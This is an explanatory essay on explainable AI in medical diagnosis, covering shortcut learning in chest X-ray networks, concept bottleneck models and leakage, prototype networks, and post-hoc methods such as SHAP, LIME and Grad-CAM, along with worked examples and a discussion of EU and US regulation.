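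A network could easily use this information. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from each of the two institutions. They also built samples of 20,000 patients, varying how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, a network trained to detect pneumonia did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two training sites. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one site as at the other, the network scored higher on new images from those sites but not on images from Indiana.

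Part of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore occurred because the first score was too high. The same network had an AUC of only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The Indiana result is also imprecise, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The pneumonia project used explanation to find faults before the model reached patients. This requires a global explanation or a great many local ones. The explanations must be mechanistically faithful, because one that leaves out the text marker cannot help anyone find it. They do not have to be simple, since engineers and specialists can spend weeks studying them.

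A doctor deciding about one patient needs a shorter explanation than the full model. Caruana and colleagues describe a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays, including 19 in the past year and four in the past three months, followed by large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. A doctor can compare this list of contributions with information the model lacks, for example that the stays were for a planned course of treatment that has now ended. The list doesn't show what caused the risk or what would reduce it. Only trials with clinicians can establish whether such lists improve decisions.

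After an injury, a court or a hospital may want to know who was responsible. They can often learn more about this from a record of the software version, the input data, the output and what the doctor did with it than from an account of hidden units. An explanation matters when the dispute is about whether the maker should have noticed a fault, such as a network's reliance on text markers.

Patients usually have other questions. They may want to know whether software contributed to the diagnosis, how often it is wrong for people like them, which of their findings mattered and whether they can get a second opinion. Even a complete and faithful description of the network would answer almost none of these questions, while a leaflet that answered them all would not help an engineer find a shortcut the network had learned. It is hard to assess a demand for "explainable" models without knowing which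 of these people the explanation is for.

### Testing instead of explaining

Some critics think diagnostic models don't need to be explainable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine regularly relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Doctors had good reason to use both because there was evidence that patients improved. Plausible theories of how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong, so London prefers a well-tested model without an explanation to a less accurate one with a convincing explanation.

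Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam came to a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of existing methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A saliency map may colour part of a lung, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to a shadow, the edge of a rib or the brightness of the image. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to guess something medically sensible. The three researchers therefore advised against relying on such explanations for decisions about individual patients and called for thorough validation instead. They still thought the explanations could help check a model's overall behaviour, which is how the University of Washington team used them.

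Well-designed tests can reveal a lot about a model without anyone looking inside it. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from British hospitals. The models did about as well as radiologists on other British patients but poorly on patients from a hospital in Spain. The researchers also made versions of a test set with and without other kinds of pneumonia, and looked separately at cases that radiologists had graded as mild. These tests showed what a single overall score would have hidden, that the models routinely failed on mild cases and on patients whose diagnosis was complicated by other lung diseases.

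The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug normally goes through randomised trials, while most of the tests described here reused old records. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues estimated how their network would perform in practice. It recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of these (1.3%) had a bad outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. The estimate assumed that these 132 patients would have done equally well at home, an assumption that fails for asthma.

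A trial could test that assumption. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed one that would give the model's predictions to some doctors but not others, then compare how patients fared and how many stayed at home. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. So this kind of software can meet London's standard.

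Even a trial could miss the asthma problem. Suppose that 1,743 patients are split into two equal groups, that 5% of them have asthma, about 44 in each group, and that doctors in one group follow the model and send all their asthma patients home. With the invented death rates used earlier, about nine of those patients would die instead of two. If 11% of all patients die, each group would have about 96 deaths without the model, and seven more could easily be due to chance. The harm would show up only if someone analysed the asthma patients separately, and an odd-looking rule would give them a reason to do so.

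In *Machine learning in medicine: should the pursuit of enhanced interpretability be abandoned?* (2022), Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman replied that the methods for assessing drugs don't settle who is liable when a model in effect makes a clinical decision. They also thought that bias is easier to find in a model that people can interpret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejected the choice between accuracy and readability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that a readable model is often as accurate as a black box when the inputs are meaningful measurements. The pneumonia data support her argument, but they are weaker evidence about X-rays, where the inputs are pixels.

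On this evidence, testing should decide whether a model is good enough to use, because even a convincing explanation can't show that patients do better. A network that nobody can fully explain may well be acceptable if a good trial shows that it helps patients. Explanations are still valuable, because a test finds only the faults that its cases and comparisons can reveal, and explanations suggest which cases to add.

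### When the black box is far more accurate

In the pneumonia project, caution lowered AUC by about 0.02. The loss could now be much larger. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described it as simulating a panel of clinical experts. The system works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

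If these results carried over to real patients, a hospital that refused the system for lack of an explanation would lose 47 correct diagnoses in every 100 of the hardest cases. Faults that might exist would be a very weak justification for that loss. The curves that worked for pneumonia can't readily replace the system, because they need a fixed list of findings and this system has to choose what to ask next.

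But EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the cases were simulated and that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Published cases have known answers and tidy records, and no patient's condition worsens during the wait for a test. The comparison with doctors also favors the system. Park Jeong-min (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, reported TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, while the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be more informative.

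MAI-DxO's simulated doctors propose diagnoses and debate them. Reading their reasoning could help a doctor spot a missed possibility, but the debate does not necessarily show how the system computed its answer.

### What the law requires

European and American law require makers of diagnostic software to disclose a lot about it, but neither generally requires them to reveal how a network computes its output. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes most diagnostic software as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Article 13 requires makers to design such systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override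 its output. A maker could meet many of these requirements with good documentation and a well-designed display.

The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Either way, the duties do not yet bind makers of diagnostic devices in December 2026, although the EU's older medical device rules already require clinical evidence.

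Article 86 of the Act also gives people the right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. But the right covers only certain listed uses, which include emergency triage of patients but not diagnosis in general.

EU data protection law goes further when software alone makes a decision with serious effects on someone, entitling that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scoring, that a company cannot meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula. It must explain, in terms the person can understand, which personal data it used and how. By that standard, publishing all of a network's weights would not be enough. The right will seldom apply to a diagnosis that a doctor makes with the help of software.

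In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for evidence that a diagnostic device is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It has no general requirement that makers explain how a network reaches its results internally. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. These encourage makers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance and limits and, where possible, how it reaches its results.

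Explanation matters more legally when the FDA decides whether to regulate software as a device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors can be exempt if, among other conditions, the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images cannot use this exemption, however explainable they are. A program that works from temperature and oxygen saturation might qualify, but the basis for its recommendations would have to be presented in terms a doctor can check, and a list of 600 weights would not meet that requirement.

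## Can a network be built on features that a doctor can name?

A doctor can check a network's diagnosis more easily if the network has to base it on findings that already have names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such a network to grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Radiologists grade the disease by findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. The network first scores ten of these findings, called concepts, and then predicts the grade from those scores alone. The layer that holds the scores is called the bottleneck because nothing else from the X-ray is supposed to reach the second stage.

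### From image to concepts to diagnosis

The first stage, g, turns an image x into concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The second stage, f, turns the scores into a diagnosis, ŷ = f(ĉ). Designers can convert almost any network to this form by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term that pushes each unit towards its concept. The training data therefore need a label for every concept as well as for the diagnosis.

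Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on 36,369 knee X-rays. An independent bottleneck trains the second stage on the true concept values. A sequential one trains the first stage, then trains the second on the scores that the first produces. A joint bottleneck trains both at once and minimises

loss = error in the diagnosis + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

The number λ sets how much errors in the concepts add to the loss. Suppose a knee has grade 3 and the network outputs 2.5, a squared error of 0.25. It also scores the bone spurs at 1 when the right value is 2, a squared error of 1. With λ = 1, the loss is 1.25, mostly from the bone spur error. With λ = 0.01, the loss is 0.26 and the bone spur error adds only 0.01 of it, so training does little to correct that error.

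The joint and sequential bottlenecks had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The sequential one needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Using named concepts did not reduce accuracy here, but arthritis is a favourable case, since radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. When the task was to recognise 200 bird species from features such as wing colour, the joint bottleneck misidentified 19.9% of photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%.

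### What happens when a doctor corrects a concept

A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it. Suppose that a network for chest X-rays has three concepts: consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air), fluid around the lung, and an enlarged heart. With invented weights, its second stage computes

z = −3 + 4 × consolidation + 2 × fluid − 2 × enlarged heart

and the logistic function converts z to a probability of pneumonia. For one patient the scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, so z is −0.4 and the probability is 40%. The doctor sees an obvious consolidation and changes 0.3 to 1. This adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to z, and the probability rises to 92%. The other two scores stay as they were, because only the second stage runs again.

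Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the recorded concept values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The recorded values came mostly from a single radiologist, so a radiologist working with the network might do better than either alone. Nobody tested this with real users. In a joint network trained with λ = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error because its scores matched the named concepts less closely.

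Even an accurate correction can make a diagnosis worse. Suppose the same chest network is used on a patient with heart failure, who has fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart but no pneumonia. The network misses both findings, scoring each at 0.2, and scores consolidation at 0.1. The two mistakes cancel out, so the probability of pneumonia is a reasonable 7%. If the doctor corrects only the fluid score, the probability rises to 27%. Correcting the heart score as well brings it back to 7%.

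Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found that correcting only some of a model's concepts often raises its loss. They trained bird classifiers to do well once a user has corrected all 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for every step that raises the loss reduced this share to 51.4%, and the remaining harm was very small.

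But a network can also make corrections less harmful by hardly responding to them, or by starting from a worse answer. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, repeated the bird experiment with 80 sets of concepts. The penalty reduced the harm in all 80 but also raised the overall loss in all 80, and almost all of that increase was in the loss before any correction. They saw a similar problem in breast ultrasound when they trained a network on the worst possible correction of each image instead of the average one. Corrections became less harmful, but in all 21 comparisons the lost benefit was greater than the harm avoided. For a hospital, the useful measure is the quality of the diagnosis after correction.

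### Learned examples instead of definitions

Some findings are easier to show than to define. A prototype network compares parts of an image with examples it has learned, so its explanations take the form "this part looks like that one". Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built one for masses in mammograms. It first classifies the margin (edge) of the mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with lines radiating outwards, a typical sign of cancer). It then predicts from the margin whether the mass is malignant.

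Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, each described by 512 numbers. The network also stores eleven prototypes, which are patches from training images: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. For every patch and prototype, it computes the squared distance d between their numbers and converts this to a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

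Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, an identical patch scores 9.2, one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7 and one at a squared distance of 9 scores 0.1. The network averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype, and a weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of margin. The malignancy score is −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated, which a final step rescales to a probability. A radiologist can see which part of the mammogram matched, which training image it matched and how much the match affected the score.

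Barnett and colleagues first tried an existing prototype design, which was accurate but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. So they had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and added a penalty for matches elsewhere. On 78 test images, the new network had an AUC of 0.951 for margin type, compared with 0.947 for a black box. For malignancy, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted black box and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. The malignancy test had only 75 images, so the 0.03 gap between the networks could easily be due to chance.

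To test the explanations, the researchers checked the location of the 5% of pixels that matched a prototype most strongly. On average, 94% of these were inside the lesion, compared with 51% for the older prototype design and 45–53% for saliency maps of the black box. Only 41% were on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked, but this was still higher than the 21–24% for the other methods. The new network had an advantage because its training penalised matches in the wrong place.

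As with saliency maps, finding the right location doesn't show that the network used it for the right reason. A matching patch may also reflect other parts of the image. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the grid inside a deep network need not line up with the image, and that each point in it can draw on most of the picture.

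### When a score carries more than its name

The main weakness of concept bottlenecks is leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images. They then trained a first stage to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the second stage should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

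The scores should all have been 0, but they varied slightly with the shapes of the digits. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main way the images differ. The second stage learned to use these small differences. In a hospital, a network might likewise score bone spurs at 0.02 in healthy knees from one scanner and 0.08 in those from another. A shortcut like the text markers on the COVID-19 X-rays could then pass through the bottleneck as part of the score for a medical finding, and a doctor who looked at the scores would see nothing wrong.

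Missing concepts make leakage worse. In a second experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two determine the answer in only half of the cases, when both are positive or neither is, so they allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third quantity in its scores for the other two.

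Saralajew and colleagues found signs of the same thing in the bird photographs that researchers often use to compare these models. Classifiers given the true concept labels of each photograph named the species correctly at most 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since the yes-or-no labels are noisy and leave out some of what a photograph shows. But when the team limited the first stage to small patches of the image, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the extra information had therefore come from outside the small area where a feature such as a curved beak would be visible.

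The usual training labels encourage this because they assign the same concepts to every photograph of a species, including concepts that aren't visible in the photograph. A network can predict these labels perfectly by recognising the species and then inferring the concepts from it. Medical data would have the same fault if someone inferred the recorded findings from the diagnosis.

### Attempts to stop the leak

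In the digit experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained the network on the concepts before training it on the final task, but this did not prevent the problem. They also tried adding a spare unit for whatever the concept list leaves out, but the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

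A more drastic repair is to round every score to 0 or 1, which removes the small differences. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such networks leak less but start from a much lower accuracy and improve slowly when a user corrects only a few concepts. Rounding doesn't always stop the leak, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. The method in the 2026 paper instead penalises surplus information during training, and its accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected. Limiting the first stage to small patches of the image also helps, but in the bird study the network still used the head as evidence for the colour of the wings and tail.

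Researchers can measure leakage by how much more information a predicted concept carries about the diagnosis than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. A third design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useful only with evidence that the network relies on its concepts.

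Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argued that some leakage is harmless, and even necessary when the concept list is incomplete, as long as information about each concept stays in that concept's own score. This may be true for accuracy, but Verghese and colleagues proved that a network can come arbitrarily close to the proposed conditions and still give much worse answers after a correction. Leaked information is also a problem for a doctor who wants to know why the network suspects cancer, even if it improves the answer, because it doesn't correspond to any feature the doctor can name.

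### The cost in labels and accuracy

Experts have to provide the concept labels. For one of the ultrasound datasets that Lai and colleagues used, a breast radiologist and a sonographer, with eight and nine years of experience, each described six features of every image, such as the shape of the margin. A third reader with 16 years of experience settled their disagreements. Even with these labels, the networks predicted the concepts poorly.

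A language model can supply concepts with less effort. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studied acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, in 1,953 intensive-care patients. A bottleneck with 14 concepts from the patients' records, mostly scores of organ failure, performed about as well as ordinary networks. The language model Llama-3 then read the clinical notes and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had pneumonia. Adding the answers as concepts improved the bottleneck by 10–20% on all measures. In a separate group of 50 patients, the bottleneck found 20 of the 21 ARDS cases (95%) with the added concepts and 12 (57%) without them.

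However, one of the added concepts was the language model's assessment of whether the patient had ARDS, often based on a discharge summary that states the final diagnosis. The expert who assigned the true labels had also read the notes. Narain and colleagues expected concepts from the notes to reduce leakage, but a concept that is nearly the diagnosis explains very little. A doctor who has to decide before the discharge summary is written also would not have this concept.

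Their tests of correction are hard to interpret too. They corrected concepts only for patients whom the network had misdiagnosed, so no correction could turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the plain bottleneck, setting concepts to their true values repaired 24 of 77 missed cases, while setting them to the average for all patients repaired 26. Because the averages worked at least as well as the true values, these repairs are poor evidence that the network uses the concepts as their names suggest. The expanded model gave a better result for false alarms, where true values repaired 45 of 55 and averages repaired only 10.

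Another way to check whether a network uses a concept is to remove it. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) did this with a system that grades knee arthritis from named features. Without the evidence about joint space, the system recognised 0% of the most severe cases, down from 88%. A radiologist would expect this, because narrowing of the joint space largely defines the higher grades. But the system was much less reliable on bone spurs, where its agreement with the human labels was 0.38 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

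*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports the opposite pattern for growths in the bowel. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 93.8%, and setting any one concept to zero changed it by less than one percentage point. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model weighs many features together, as endoscopists do. That is possible, but the result would be the same if every concept score carried a little information about the diagnosis.

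These medical studies found no accuracy gap for knees or ARDS and a small one, about 0.03 in AUC, for mammograms. The true gap may be larger, because a leaking bottleneck gets some of its accuracy from information it was supposed to exclude. The fall from 72% to 43% for birds suggests that the gap can be large when the concepts describe only part of what matters.

### Fuzzy rules over named concepts

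A concept score between 0 and 1 can serve directly as an input to a fuzzy rule, such as "If there is consolidation and the heart is not enlarged, then pneumonia is likely." The first chest patient scored 0.3 for consolidation and 0.1 for an enlarged heart, so the rule fires at min(0.3, 1 − 0.1) = 0.3. After the doctor corrects the consolidation score to 1, it fires at min(1, 0.9) = 0.9. A doctor can dispute either the finding or the rule, which is harder when the second stage is made of many weighted sums. The combination is attractive because the first stage handles the pixels and the rules use only words that doctors already use. Rules could also replace the second stage entirely, as in networks whose layers are fuzzy rules.

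Papers differ on what the scores mean, though. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) treats them as degrees of truth, while *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) treats them as probabilities and rounds them before applying its rules. A score of 0.3 for consolidation could mean a faint consolidation or a 30% chance of an obvious one. The fuzzy rule has the same firing strength in both cases, but a doctor might order another scan only in the second.

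The rules may also explain only part of the decision. The medical classifier in *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* (2024) derives fuzzy rules from its concepts, but its last layer also receives a numerical summary of the whole image, so a diagnosis can depend on information that is not in any rule. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) builds rules for images of the digestive tract from similarity to learned prototypes. To keep the rules short, it includes only the strongest conditions for each class, although the evidence for a class comes from all of its prototypes.

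Even when the rules compute the whole answer, they are only as meaningful as the concepts in them. The data in the digit experiment contain no 4s, yet a rule such as "If 'is 4' is slightly raised, then the digit is even" could help to sort the images correctly. The rule would be part of the actual computation, and its arithmetic would be easy to follow.

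## What can be explained after a network has been trained?

A hospital that already uses a network can't easily rebuild it around named concepts, but it can still get a post-hoc explanation, which describes how a finished model behaves without changing it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) surveyed about 400 papers and divided the field into models that people can understand directly and methods that explain a model afterwards. Most of the methods in this section produce attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to one output. These methods need no concept labels, and some work with any model.

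### Gradients and saliency maps

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. In the earlier network with three ReLU units, a patient at 39 °C and 90% saturation has a risk score of 6, from the formula 4f + 2d − 14. The gradient is therefore 4 points per degree of fever and 2 points per percentage point of oxygen deficit. For an image, software computes a gradient for every pixel and displays the results as a saliency map.

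A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, so it can be small even for the findings that matter most. If a logistic unit outputs a probability p, its gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%. The findings that made the network nearly certain can then seem unimportant. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a healthy patient, to the actual patient, and multiplying each finding's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. With a baseline of 37 °C and 96%, fever contributes 2.8 and oxygen 3.2, which add up to the score of 6.

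Medical studies often use Grad-CAM, which works on the last convolutional layer, where the image is a coarse grid with many numbers at each position, one per channel. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive totals. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used a network with a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

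In networks of that design, the cells of the map add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values. The map therefore shows where the evidence was but can't serve as an independent check on it, and a high score for a wrong diagnosis also produces a strong map. The map also doesn't show whether two bright regions mattered separately or only in combination.

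### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, shares out an output among the features using the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine revealing a patient's findings to the network one at a time, in random order, while the others stay at baseline values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment someone reveals it:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

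Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can be added in only two orders. For the patient at 39 °C and 90% oxygen saturation, the network's output is 0 at the healthy baseline, 2 with only the fever, 2 with only the low oxygen, and 6 with both. Fever adds 2 if it comes first and 6 − 2 = 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Low oxygen also has a Shapley value of 3. The values always add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output.

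Two of the six points come from the third unit, which for this patient adds points only if both findings are present. SHAP divides these two points equally between the findings, so the explanation doesn't show that the points depend on the combination. The table compares this network with three others that use the same findings differently.

| Network | Fever only | Low oxygen only | Both | SHAP for fever | SHAP for oxygen |
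|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ReLU units | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Adds the two findings | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Needs both findings | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Needs either finding | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A doctor who sees "fever 3, oxygen 3" can't tell which of these networks produced the score, although the networks would give very different outputs for a patient with fever and normal oxygen. Extensions of SHAP give pairs of features their own scores, but ten features form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

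The values also depend on the baseline. If a hospital used a typical patient from a fever ward as its baseline, at 39 °C and 96%, fever would get 0 and oxygen 4. The full calculation is rarely possible. The 46 findings in the pneumonia project have about 70 trillion subsets, so software has to estimate the values from a sample. Many of the combinations it tries may be unrealistic, such as one patient's high fever with another's normal heart rate. *Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* (2025), whose method uses SHAP to choose features before it extracts fuzzy rules, also notes that people can misread importance scores when features are correlated.

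### A simple model or a rule for one patient

LIME fits a surrogate to the network in the neighbourhood of one patient. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, describe three steps. The software creates many variants of the patient by changing the findings at random, gives more weight to variants that are closer to the patient, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the network's outputs for them. The surrogate g is the one that minimises

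Σ weight(x′) × [network(x′) − g(x′)]² + penalty for complexity

where x′ runs over the variants. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood the user chooses. For the patient at 39 °C and 90%, a very small neighbourhood gives coefficients of 4 and 2, the same as the gradient. A larger one includes patients for whom some units are off, so the coefficients will usually be smaller. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also list instability as a weakness, because a new random set of variants can give a different explanation. Another weakness is that a weighted sum can't represent a requirement for both findings. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the weighted sum with a small neural decision tree, which can represent this requirement and matched the original models more closely on several datasets.

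Anchors, another method for single cases, produces a crisp rule under which the network's answer should stay the same with high probability. The rule's coverage is the share of patients to whom it applies, and its precision is the share of those patients for whom the network gives the same answer as the rule. Suppose a score of 5 or more counts as high risk. An anchor for the same patient could be "If temperature is at least 39 °C and saturation is at most 90%, then risk is high." Neither condition alone guarantees a high score, but everyone who meets both scores at least 6, so the precision is 100%.

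This rule shows a combination, and it would be different for the network that needs only one of the two findings, because one condition is enough there. But it would be the same for the other three networks in the table. The rule can also leave out a finding that the network needs. If nearly all patients with such a fever also have low saturation, "temperature is at least 39 °C" might reach a precision of 95% on its own.

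### Why the methods disagree

For this patient, the gradient is larger for fever than for oxygen, integrated gradients rank oxygen first, and SHAP ranks the two equally. All three results are calculated correctly. They differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change from the patient's present state, while the other two methods compare the patient with a healthy baseline in different ways. A doctor who sees only one result would not know that the order depends on the method.

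Such disagreement is common in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into the problem in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to settle it. Chapagai and colleagues found similar disagreement on chest X-rays. They measured how much of each explanation fell on the chest and compared the methods by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME agreed poorly with both. For a vision transformer, a different type of image network, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM differed from both.

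### Would the map change if the network knew nothing?

If methods disagree, we need a way to tell which of them depend on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and checked whether the saliency map changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so it had to memorise wrong answers, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

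Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. The result for integrated gradients was less clear. After much of the network had become random, the signs of the scores no longer matched, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so a map can look convincing because it reproduces the picture.

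*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed, however, that the results depend on the task, which makes a failure hard to interpret. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing also proves little, because a map that changes with the weights can still highlight the wrong features.

### Comparing the maps with radiologists

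Another approach is to compare the maps with the places where doctors see disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and a separate group did the same as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the benchmark. Its hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point fell inside the outline, was 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for lung lesions, which are often small. The network was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

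As Saporta and colleagues acknowledge, either the map or the network could cause a poor result. If a network relies on a text marker, a faithful map should highlight the marker and miss the disease. Conversely, a method that always coloured the middle of the lungs would sometimes score well without revealing anything about the network.

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues examined whether a plausible map means that the diagnosis is more likely to be right. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms. If maps were a good safeguard, the maps for these false alarms should have looked worse than those for correct findings. The researchers judged the maps by how strongly they were concentrated on the chest.

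The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had passed the check with random weights, but at the NIH their concentration distinguished correct findings from false alarms with an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. The network's confidence reached 0.646. In Hanoi, the AUC was 0.618 for the maps and 0.685 for confidence. Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence did not raise its AUC by more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse.

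This is strong evidence against using such a score as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence against doctors using the maps. When a network mistakes a rib for a tumour, its map is still centred on the chest, but a radiologist might notice the rib. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

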